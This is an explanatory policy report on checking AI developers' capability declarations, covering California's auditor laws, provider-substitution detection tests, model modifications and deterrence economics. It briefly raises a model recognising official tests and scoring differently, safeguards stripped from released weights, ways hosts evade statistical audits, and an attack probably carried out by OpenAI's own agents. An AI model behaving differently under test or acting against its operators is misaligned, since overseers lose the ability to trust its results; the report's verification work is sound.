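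The Gujarat reform would not have caught Volkswagen, because a second team repeating the laboratory test would have measured the same low emissions. M's testers should therefore also test M under conditions that resemble ordinary use. They could mix the hazardous-skills questions with routine work in the bank's software and compare the answers with those from the official test. A much higher score in the bank's software would suggest that M had recognised the official test or that the testers had set that test up badly. If the scores were similar, M might still have recognised the questions in both tests.

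### California's AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. According to Mondaq, AB 1405 requires auditors to register from January 2029 if they carry out audits needed to comply with state AI law. An auditor may not assess its own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the audit's subject at the client within the previous 12 months. The audit report must describe the audit's limitations and any faults the client needs to correct, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

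SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations", which must show the state their expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, unlike the law in Illinois. A developer that does commission one still hires the auditor itself, as the plants did under Gujarat's old arrangement.

An audit under SB 813 may give a developer some legal protection. If someone sues over harm that a model caused, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the outcome. The precise meaning is unclear, as Mondaq notes, but a court could treat the audit as a mitigating factor. This protection is weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity, because the law does not require the court to assume that an audited developer complied. That caution is sensible while there is so little evidence about the quality of AI audits, since a presumption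 could protect a developer that had chosen a lenient auditor.

Nine days later Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the rules on verification organisations and 1 December 2027 for the state's registry of auditors. It also asked the Government Operations Agency to recommend further changes to the law by 16 November 2026. The agency had to consider four:

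- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers to carry out periodic audits
- having outsiders verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and checking regularly that it works
- making developers report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The agency published its recommendations in November. The state would set minimum standards, and independent organisations would test models during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These organisations would need a licence. They would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous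 AI models* reports. Unredacted findings would be better for regulators than the summaries that developers choose to publish.

CalMatters reports that the state would also be able to revoke licences and should consider assigning auditors to developers itself. Assigning auditors would copy part of the Gujarat reform. To follow it more closely, the state could also fix the auditors' fees and pay second teams to repeat some of the tests. It might also need to rotate auditors placed inside laboratories, since people who work beside a developer's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them.

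Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. Together, these measures would come closer to an aircraft's operating limitations than any reporting duty in California's current law, because the state would set a limit and receive some of the figures needed to check it. The recommendations will become binding only if the legislature enacts them.

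### The White House accord

At the federal level, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on 29 September 2026. According to the National Law Review, each company is to set up internal controls on its models' capabilities and behaviour and have an internal team check that the controls work. An external auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

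Banks and listed companies use similar arrangements, but the accord is voluntary. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, how independent the auditor must be, what the auditor must test or whether the company has to publish the result. A company could announce that it had passed an audit without telling customers what the auditor examined.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, sees companies' freedom to choose their auditor as an advantage because it avoids the problems of government licensing. It also notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish companies that break their public promises. That threat could deter a company from claiming an audit that never happened. It would do less to deter a company from getting a narrow audit from a friendly auditor, since the company would have kept its promise. In the Gujarat experiment,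 the regulator removed the freedom to choose an auditor, and reporting became more honest.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may write the missing rules for auditors themselves. They plan a standards body that would set qualifications for AI auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relies on reporting by The Information. Common qualifications could exclude incompetent auditors, but the largest developers would then influence who can become an auditor as well as deciding whom to hire.

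### Hosted and openly released models

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and customers reach it over the internet. An openly released model has published weights that anyone can download. This matters for certification because a host can refuse to run an unapproved version, but a developer that has published the weights can't stop others from running one.

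The table applies the four conditions under which self-declaration seems to work in other industries, assuming a regulator has adapted each arrangement to AI models. "Assigned auditors" refers to the new arrangement in Gujarat. None of the arrangements has an agreed test for hazardous skills yet, so the third column shows who would supply one.

| Arrangement and model | Does the model stay as declared? | Who would supply an agreed test? | Can authorities test samples? | Does a findable party pay for a false claim? |
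|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity, hosted | Only if the provider reassesses substantial changes | Standards bodies | Yes, through the service | Yes, the provider |
| Presumption of conformity, open | The published file does; altered copies may not | Standards bodies | Yes, by downloading the file | The provider, for its own release |
| Type certificate, hosted | Yes, if the host runs only approved versions | The regulator | Yes, with access to the configuration in use | Yes, the developer or the operator |
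| Type certificate, open | Only with operators that seek approval for changes | The regulator | The published file, but not private copies | Only operators that the regulator can identify |
| Delegated certification, hosted | Yes, if the developer's staff report every change | The regulator, relying on the developer's staff | Only if the regulator keeps its own testers | Yes, the developer |
| Delegated certification, open | The published file does; altered copies may not | The regulator, relying on the developer's staff | Yes, and so can independent researchers | The developer, for its own release |
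| Assigned auditors, hosted | Known only at each audit, unless logs cover the time between | The regulator, with second teams to expose weak methods | Yes, and second teams can repeat the test | Yes, the developer; the auditor may lose its licence |
| Assigned auditors, open | The published file does; auditors cannot follow every copy | The regulator, with second teams to expose weak methods | Yes, by downloading the file | The developer and auditor, but only for the version audited |

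## Does a declared limit survive copying and reconfiguration?

M's declaration covers one file in one configuration. Before relying on the declaration, an operator needs to know whether its copy is the declared one, and whether the limits still hold after someone has changed the copy or the software around it. A bank with its own copy can identify the file from its hash, but a customer that reaches M over the internet has to judge from the answers it receives.

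### Substitution by hosts and resellers

A company that hosts M can save money by running a cheaper model and charging for M. M's declaration would not cover the substitute. A cheaper model is usually weaker, so it may well score below 40% on the hazardous-skills test. But its safeguards may be worse than M's, and the customer has no test results for it.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the answers come from. It identifies 17 of these services used in 187 research papers, and compares three of them with the developers' own services. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google, but only about 37% through the resellers.

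They also sent prepared questions to 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one service) and compared the answers with those of known models. At 11 of the 24, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

Some of these matches may be wrong. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 mini most resembled the larger GPT-5, which a reseller would have little reason to supply at the lower price. But errors are unlikely to explain all 11, because in a trial on six endpoints whose true model the researchers knew, the method wrongly flagged only 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The resellers are also unusual, since individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. An established cloud company has more to lose if it is caught substituting a model.

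The resellers' versions were sometimes safer and sometimes more dangerous than the developers' own. When Zhang and colleagues sent disguised harmful requests, all three resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than Google's. One reseller's GPT-5 mini scored twice as high for harm as OpenAI's on one type of request, though both scores were close to zero. A customer therefore can't assume that the developer's findings about safeguards apply to a reseller's version.

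In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell access to several developers' models through one account. They too found that models had been substituted without notice. Besides the answers, they checked the bills, the response times and whether the model remembered facts from earlier in a 25-turn conversation. A customer can make these checks without the model's weights, but they are indirect, since slow responses or forgotten facts may come from the right model running with too little capacity.

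### Statistical tests of a service's answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who have a trusted copy of the advertised model. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the service and the trusted copy, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. The test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they match. If the service runs the advertised model, its answers should match the trusted copy's about as often as the trusted copy's answers match each other.

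A gap between the two rates could still be due to chance. One test is to mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and measure the gap again, many times over. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test flags the service. An honest service has a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each side, the test had a median detection rate of 77% in simulations where the researchers compressed a model or added a hidden statistical mark to its output. It detected every replacement of one model with another, except between some models in Meta's Llama family, where it succeeded about three-quarters of the time. An audit of a real service cost less than $1.

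In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11 as different from Meta's originals. A flag does not prove dishonesty, because the host may have compressed the model to save memory or set up its software differently. But some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. One of the researchers, Liang, co-founded Together AI, a host whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and published their code and data so others can check the analysis.

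The test is much weaker against a host that substitutes only some of the answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter model with answers from the original. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest service. A host could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. Asking the model for its name helps little, because the host can instruct it to give a false one.

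*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution, where a host uses another model for only some answers. The test uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is compared with what the model would normally write. Honest hosts choose different settings, which can make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for the average. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the expected level. Too many of these suggest that some answers came from another model.

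The company tested this with 200 requests, with a cheaper model answering 10% of them. Under ordinary customer settings, the test detected the substitution in 69% of trials for Qwen3.8-27B and in all trials for Gemma-4-31B. When answers were limited to 30 tokens, the rates fell to 33% and 89%. The company also adapted two older tests, including that of Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of legitimate settings. These detected nothing on the short answers.

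These are the company's own results. The test detected none of the 10% substitutions under ordinary settings, even with 400 requests, when the substitute was the previous Qwen release running on its developer's own platform. It detected 69% when another host ran the same release. The customer cannot know in advance which case applies.

Repeated audits also make a false alarm more likely. Across 26 honest endpoints, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9% per audit. A bank that audited a host with that rate every month would have a 58% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, assuming the audits were independent. The bank should repeat a failed test with new prompts before accusing anyone.

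Both tests need a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a method that also needs one, and acknowledges that this restricts the method to openly released models. If M's developer gives the weights only to hosts and large customers, an ordinary customer of one of those hosts cannot run these tests, so the developer or an auditor with a copy would have to run them.

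### Watching for changes without the weights

A customer without the weights can compare a service's current behaviour with its past behaviour. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages, each taken over ten requests in the experiments. On altered versions of five small models, the test could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

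Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, returned these probabilities. The test also reacts to new chips or software, so a customer who sees a change has to ask the host what caused it. And it shows only whether a service has changed since the customer's first measurement. If the host was already running a substitute then, later checks will still match.

Some tests also react to changes in configuration. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model in 78% of audits and a small change in the randomness setting in only 8%. But it flagged a change in reasoning effort in 61%, with the same model. A customer of M would want to know about this change, because more reasoning could raise M's score. However, the customer could not tell from the flag alone whether the host had changed the model or the reasoning effort.

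The host could remove much of this doubt with a signed attestation from the chip. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model in the protected area of an H100 and found that, with 64 simultaneous requests, the chip produced about 3% fewer tokens per second than without protection. This slowdown is a poor reason for a busy host to refuse, though the host would also have to set up the system and let customers check the reports.

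### Recomputing logged answers

If an operator logs M's prompts and answers, an auditor with the weights can check whether M wrote the answers. Rerunning the prompts and comparing the answers word for word would not work, because rounding differences between runs can change what M writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers.

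Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking one token at a time. The auditor feeds the logged prompt and answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the token it would have chosen at each position, given the logged text before it. Because each calculation uses the logged text, a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the next. The auditor also needs the seed, a number that determines the software's random choices. With the same seed and the right model, more than 98% of tokens matched.

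A slightly altered model may also match the trusted copy on more than 95% of tokens, so the percentage of matches is not enough to identify it. At each mismatch, the test measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own token than the one in the output, and averages this over many tokens. When the researchers stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, the test distinguished the altered model's output from the unaltered model's almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

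The reported results are for a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, an auditor who checked 300 honest answers one by one would see about three fail, so a few failures would not prove tampering. The test also performed worse when honest operators used different chips. For one 30-billion-parameter model, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a small increase in the randomness setting.

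This would be a useful check on the bank's log. An auditor with a copy of M could check a few hundred randomly chosen answers in less computing time than M took to write them, because a model reads text several times faster than it produces it. The check also covers part of the configuration. If the log contained the approved instructions but the bank had used others, the recomputed tokens should not match the logged ones.

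The bank would have to record the seed for every answer and keep the full prompts, which may contain customers' personal data. Recomputation also can't reveal answers the bank never logged. If an auditor checks only answers generated with randomness turned off, which need no seed, a dishonest host could run the right model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

### What each change does to the model

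A matching hash does not settle whether M still keeps its limits, because several important changes leave the weights alone.

| Change | Does the hash of the weights change? | Likely effect on capability | Who holds a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes, unless the changes are in a separate file | Can raise a narrow skill or weaken safeguards | Whoever did the training, and any cloud company that rented out the chips |
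| Compression | Yes | Usually a small loss | The operator |
| Merging with another model | Yes | Can combine the skills of both | Whoever merged them |
| Added tools | No | Can be large, for example with web search | The operator, in its settings and network traffic |
| Changed instructions | No | From negligible to large | The operator, in its settings history |
| More inference compute | No | Often large on hard problems | The operator or host, in its token log |

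Changes to M's instructions, safeguard settings or tools would still alter the hash of its signed manifest, but a larger inference budget would not.

A check of the weights file can miss fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method, puts its changes in a small separate file that the software loads together with the original weights. The original file's hash stays the same, but the model behaves differently. An auditor should therefore hash every file that the running software loads. Chauvin and colleagues found that LoRA changes were also difficult to detect from a service's output with all the methods they tried.

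Compression, by contrast, changes the hash but often has little effect on capability. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with a compressed version that stored each weight in one byte. The compressed version scored 77.8% on a general-knowledge test, down from 78.2%, and 87.5% on school mathematics, down from 88.4%. A smaller Llama model's score on harder mathematics fell further, from 20.4% to 15.2%. Such losses would not take a model over a capability ceiling, but compression may also weaken safeguards, which these tests do not measure. The bank should ask the developer to retest the compressed file and add its hash to the declaration.

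Merging combines the weights of two models with the same structure, for example by averaging them. It takes almost no computation and no training data. Someone could merge M with a version that another company had fine-tuned on biology, and the result might keep some of the added knowledge. No training run would appear in a cloud company's bill, and the source files might be the only evidence of the merge.

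Changed instructions can alter a model's behaviour within minutes. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which someone deployed modified instructions to the version of Grok on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A check of Grok's weights would have found nothing wrong. The bank should keep a history of M's instructions that no single employee can edit.

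**More inference compute** helped a 32-billion-parameter model in *s1* (2025). Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 worked examples, then made it reason for longer by preventing it from stopping. With no further training, its score on a US mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers out of 30.

Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a larger effect. One reseller's version of DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 39 percentage points lower on the following year's competition than DeepSeek's own service. Its answers most resembled those of DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason at length before answering. If the reseller only turned off the reasoning, that change accounts for most of the 39-point difference, but the reseller may also have used a different model.

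Changes to the surrounding software can matter as much. The two settings that raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 25 points left its weights unchanged. A gain of 7 points would raise M's score on the hazardous-skills test from 31% to 38%, and a gain of 25 points would raise it to 56%, well over the ceiling. Gains in mathematics and puzzles may not carry over to hazardous skills, but the developer needs to test this before the bank gives M more tools or more time to reason.

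### Hosted models and released weights

The developer of a hosted model can log every request and restrict what customers do. If the developer learns of a prompt that takes M above 40%, it can block the prompt, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw M for everyone at once. The same control lets the developer change M without telling customers, so they have a reason to monitor the service even if they trust the developer.

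Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer log how others use the model or withdraw their access. People can run copies that have no connection to the developer, and those copies remain even if the developer deletes the original file. They can also remove the safeguards, usually with far less computation than the original training took.

A capability limit for released weights should therefore not depend on the model refusing to answer. The developer should measure the score without safeguards, and again after skilled testers try to fine-tune the model for the hazard. Even then, the declaration can cover only the published file and the kinds of change the testers tried. A promise about scale, such as at most 200 copies, would be meaningless because nobody can count the copies.

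Anyone can download released weights, check the file's hash, repeat the developer's tests and compare a host's answers with those of a trusted copy. If the developer keeps the weights private, outsiders depend on that developer for much of this. Publishing the weights therefore gives customers better evidence about the original model, but they still have none about most of its copies.

M is between the two cases. The bank holds the weights under a contract, so the developer knows who has them and can sue if the bank breaks the agreement. But the developer cannot see the bank's logs unless the bank shares them, and cannot switch off the bank's copy. If an employee took the files home, M could spread like a released model even though no one had decided to release it.

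### The Commission's one-third rule

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission treats that much compute as a sign that the modification has significantly changed what the model can do or the risks it poses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties cover only the modification.

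For M, the threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 6.3 × 10^24. Reaching it would take about eight days on 8,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The table compares this threshold with changes a company might make.

| Change to M | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the original | Above one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second long period of training | 5 × 10^24 | 79% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with 2% of the original compute | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2% | No |
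| Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked examples | About 2 × 10^19 | 0.0003% | No |
| Compression or merging | Almost none | About 0% | No |
| New tools, new instructions or more inference compute | None | 0% | No |

The 2% row corresponds to the experiment that raised a small model's score in school mathematics by 23 points. The row below it is a rough estimate based on *s1*, in which Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model for 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised its score on the mathematics competition from about 27% to 50%. M is about twice as large as that model, so similar fine-tuning might need twice the compute, which is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Both experiments show that a model can improve a lot on a narrow task with very little compute, though neither tested dangerous skills.

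Several companies in sequence could also push M past its declared ceiling while each stays under the one-third threshold. Suppose one company adds 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training to M and passes the result to a second, which adds the same amount. Each has used less than a third of the compute used to train the model it received, but the total is now 10.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the ceiling. A single company would need to add 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to exceed the ceiling, so it would cross the threshold first.

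If a company does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use a lower threshold. For a model below the systemic-risk threshold, the company becomes a provider if it modifies the model using more than a third of 10^23 FLOP, or 3.3 × 10^22. This is 1/63 of the normal threshold for M, and the 2% fine-tuning would exceed it. A company that plans to modify M therefore has a practical reason to ask the developer for its compute figure.

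The one-third rule determines who must submit paperwork to the EU. It is reasonable for that purpose because a company can work out how much compute it will use before it starts, without testing anything, and a much lower threshold could impose a provider's duties on thousands of small firms that fine-tune models for harmless tasks. The rule was not designed to show the bank whether M's score is still below 40%.

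The Commission's Joint Research Centre has published a proposal to judge modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. For M, testers could put the same questions to the original and the modified version and compare the answers one by one. Comparing only total scores could miss a change, since a model might lose skill in one subject and gain as much in another. They would also have to run the original twice to see how much its answers vary by chance.

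Behavioural tests would identify the changes that matter, however much compute they take. But they take more work than counting operations, somebody has to decide how much change is too much, and the testers may fail to get the model to show a new skill. A regulator could use compute to identify the largest modifications and reserve behavioural tests for changes with a plausible link to a hazard. The bank's contract can be simpler and require a new hazardous-skills test whenever the bank loads a new file, adds a tool or raises the token budget, even if the change takes little compute.

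### Radio power and mining speed

Other manufacturers have tried to enforce limits in software after selling a product. A Wi-Fi router's software controls which channels it uses and how strongly it transmits. In the US, the manufacturer needs approval for the router under Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules. If someone else modifies an approved device without the manufacturer's authority, that person becomes responsible for its compliance. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, this transfer does not depend on how much work the modification took.

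In 2016 the router maker TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 to settle an FCC investigation. Its software had let American customers choose another country's settings, which allowed some routers to transmit above their approved power on certain channels. Customers changed the setting themselves, but TP-Link had supplied the option. M's developer would be in a similar position if it declared "no internet access" and delivered M with a switch that turned access on.

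The FCC had separately required makers of routers that use the 5 GHz band, which is partly shared with weather radar, to stop outsiders from installing software that would break the radio limits. TP-Link had responded by blocking all outside software, including software people installed for better security or extra features. In the settlement, it agreed to work with chip makers and open-source developers on ways to allow such software while protecting the radio limits. AI developers could make the same mistake by locking a model's whole configuration when only a few settings affect the declared limit.

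An inspector can measure a router's signal from outside the building, but a modified copy of M in a private data centre gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors have to rely more on the operator's records.

Nvidia's attempt to limit its graphics cards shows how a software limit fares when customers can earn money by removing it. In February 2021 the company released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed, in order to keep the cards available for gamers. Nvidia said that the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software checked one another to prevent the limit's removal.

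The next month Nvidia accidentally published a test version of the driver that lifted the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the file, but people had already copied it. Nvidia then sold cards with a revised limiter. Within months, mining software developers recovered much of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had recovered all of it. Nvidia removed the limit later that year, after Ethereum stopped using mining.

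The revised limiter slowed miners down for a while, so a software limit can be worth having even if it eventually fails. But Nvidia had advantages that a developer of released weights lacks. It designed the chip, and the cards needed its drivers to run at full speed. M's weights can run on any suitable chip with software that anyone can rewrite, and its developer can't repair a broken limit by releasing a new driver.

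## How much trust does an unverified declaration deserve?

The bank did not see M's training, and nobody can follow every copy of M, so part of the bank's trust in the declaration has to rest on the developer's incentives. A developer that expects to lose more from a false declaration than it gains has a reason to be honest even if nobody checks its figures.

### When a false declaration pays

A false declaration does not pay if

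p × F > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects and proves the falsehood, F is what the developer then loses, and G is what it gains by making the false statement.

Suppose a firm with a yearly turnover of $10 billion would gain $50 million by understating a model's training compute, because it could release the model sooner. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the gain if the chance of detection were above one in six (50/300). A penalty of $1 million, the maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois, would leave the firm $49 million ahead even if detection were certain.

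The table adds other losses, with invented amounts for refunds and lost sales.

| What the firm loses if someone proves the falsehood | Total | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| State penalty | $1 million | None is high enough |
| State penalty and refunds of $1 million to each of 100 customers | $101 million | 50% |
| Maximum EU fine | $300 million | 17% |
| Maximum EU fine, the same refunds and $200 million in lost sales | $600 million | 8% |

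The Commission could impose the fine only if the false figure also broke the AI Act, for example by hiding that the model had crossed the systemic-risk threshold. It could also impose a smaller fine. A $100 million fine would deter the firm only if the chance of detection were above 50%.

Contracts that entitle customers to refunds can add to the firm's loss. One bank's refund hardly matters to a firm of this size, but refunds to a hundred customers would matter more than the state penalty. People harmed by the model may also win damages, though they might have to show that the false declaration contributed to the harm. Damage to the firm's reputation is harder to estimate, because customers may stay with a developer that misled them if its model is better than the alternatives.

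A developer can't pay a fine larger than its assets. If a start-up with $20 million left could gain $50 million from a false declaration, no fine would deter it.

To deter cheating, detection also has to lead to proof. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya applies the same condition to states that want to cheat secretly on an AI agreement. He notes that a mismatch in the records does not show whether fraud or a technical fault caused it. Suppose the invented firm has a 20% chance of detection but could pass off half of all discrepancies as honest mistakes. Its chance of being fined falls to 10%, and the maximum EU fine no longer deters it.

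### What the theory of self-reporting adds

Authorities often ask companies to report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when violators would do so. In the model, an authority examines some people at random and fines the violators it finds. It also lets violators confess and pay a smaller, certain penalty. A violator confesses if this penalty is no more than the fine multiplied by the chance of an examination.

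The invented firm faces a 10% chance of examination and a fine of $300 million, so it would confess if the penalty for confessing were $30 million or less. It would still break the rule, because it gains $50 million by doing so. Confession therefore doesn't deter more violations in this model, but the authority can achieve the same deterrence at a lower cost because it doesn't have to examine the firms that confess.

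A company that reports full compliance should therefore expect the most scrutiny. When the model includes several kinds of violation, the authority most often examines people who report no violation and never examines those who admit the worst kind. The AI Act does almost the opposite, because a developer that declares less than 10^25 FLOP has less paperwork that might expose a false figure.

Mistakes in the examinations weaken deterrence. Let q0 be the share of violators that examiners wrongly clear and q1 the share of innocent people they wrongly blame. The expected fine for a violation, over and above what an innocent person risks, is then

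p × F × (1 − q0 − q1)

where p is now the chance of an examination. If examiners miss half of all violations and wrongly blame 5% of innocent firms, the last factor is 0.45, and the chance of examination needed to deter the invented firm rises from 17% to 37%. If they catch only a tenth of violations, the factor is 0.05. Even a certain examination would then add only $15 million to the firm's expected costs, so a very weak check cannot deter it, however often the authority repeats the check on different firms.

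Kaplow and Shavell give three likely reasons why people fail to report their own violations in practice. The reduction in penalty for confessing may be too small, violators may know they are unlikely to be caught, or they may not realise what they have done. The third reason is an unusual problem for AI developers. OpenAI, for example, learned days after an attack that its own agents had probably carried it out. A larger fine would not have made OpenAI report the attack sooner, though it might have led the company to monitor its agents better.

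Kaplow and Shavell note that the theory also applies to private contracts. The bank could charge the developer a small fee for an error the developer reports and demand a full refund for one the bank discovers. If the developer paid the same in both cases, it would have little reason to report errors.

### What a passed check is worth

A check also gives the bank information about this particular declaration. Suppose 100 of 1,000 declarations are false, and a check flags half of the false ones and 5% of the honest ones. Then 50 false and 855 honest declarations pass, so 5.5% of those that pass are false. If the check catches only a tenth of the false ones, 90 of them pass and the share is 9.5%, barely below the 10% before the check.

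These inputs are invented, and there seem to be no measured rates for AI developers. The results depend heavily on the share of declarations that were false to begin with, as the table shows, keeping the false alarm rate at 5%.

| False before the check | Still false after a pass, if the check catches a tenth | If it catches half | If it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
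| 10% | 9.5% | 5.5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 28.9% | 18.4% | 2.2% |

A flag is also uncertain evidence. In the example with 1,000 declarations, the better check flags 50 false declarations and 45 honest ones, so the bank should ask the developer for an explanation before accusing anyone.

A check can be good at finding one kind of falsehood and nearly useless for finding another. Recalculating M's training compute would probably reveal a counting mistake but would almost never reveal a hidden training run on chips rented elsewhere. If the declaration passes, the bank can worry much less about careless errors but only slightly less about fraud.

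A second check helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent checks each catch half of the false declarations, 3% of the declarations that pass both would still be false. The second check adds little if both use the developer's token count.

### Raising the chance of detection without inspection

Whistleblowers may be the best chance of finding training that is missing from every record, but experts disagree about how effective whistleblower programmes would be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as likely to be effective, with strong precedent. Baker and colleagues agree that authorities could set them up now but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

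The chance that someone reports a hidden training run depends on how many employees know about it. If 20 know and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 33%. With five employees, it is 10%. The maximum EU fine would deter the invented firm only if the larger group knew. These figures are rough, because the 2% is a guess and the employees' decisions are unlikely to be independent. If everyone at a company believes that a rival must not win, perhaps nobody would report it.

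California and Illinois already protect some staff from retaliation, which removes one reason for silence. Rewards also encourage people to speak. Brundage and colleagues propose bounties for revealing compute that a company has left out of its accounts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. The same share would be $30 million to $90 million of a $300 million fine, but at most $300,000 of a $1 million penalty, which may not persuade an engineer to risk a career.

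Records held by independent parties, such as a cloud company's bills, make fraud harder because the developer needs their help to falsify the records. But a developer can still hide activity by not mentioning a supplier, because checkers may not know to request that supplier's records.

**Random requests** let an auditor check a very large set of records by looking at a few of them. If a fraction f of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of k records includes at least one false record is

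1 − (1 − f)^k

The number of requests an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the total number of records. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) give an example in which checking 3,200 requests would have a 96% chance of detecting false records even if only 0.1% were false. An auditor who suspected the bank of falsifying 1% of its token log would need to check only 300 requests for a 95% chance of finding a false record.

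Sampling works only if the auditor can recognise a false record and the bank can't correct it after the auditor requests the record. If the bank sent the auditor a hash of each day's log that same day, the auditor could detect such corrections, but sampling still wouldn't find an answer that the bank never logged.

Outside testing can expose a false capability limit, and the developer could encourage it by offering a reward to anyone who gets M above 40% in the permitted configuration. If skilled people tried for months and nobody claimed the reward, the bank would have somewhat better evidence than the developer's own score.

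### What deeper audits would find

Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels differ most in the kinds of deception they can expose. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026.

| Assurance | What the auditors could find | What they would still miss | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment; abilities that need skilled elicitation | Already available |
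| Moderate | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| High | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring equipment | Possibly early 2027 |
| Very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

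The last two dates assume large investments soon after the estimates were made. Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

For M, a moderate audit would mainly help check the capability limit. The auditors would repeat some of the developer's tests, which could reveal that the developer had reported only the lowest of ten scores. They would also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model in use is the one they examined. But they could not rule out the hidden 5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, so the audit would do little to deter a developer from that fraud.

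An audit can also be correct about one model but give a misleading impression of the company, because a developer may have research versions, customised versions and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it allocates its computing hardware.

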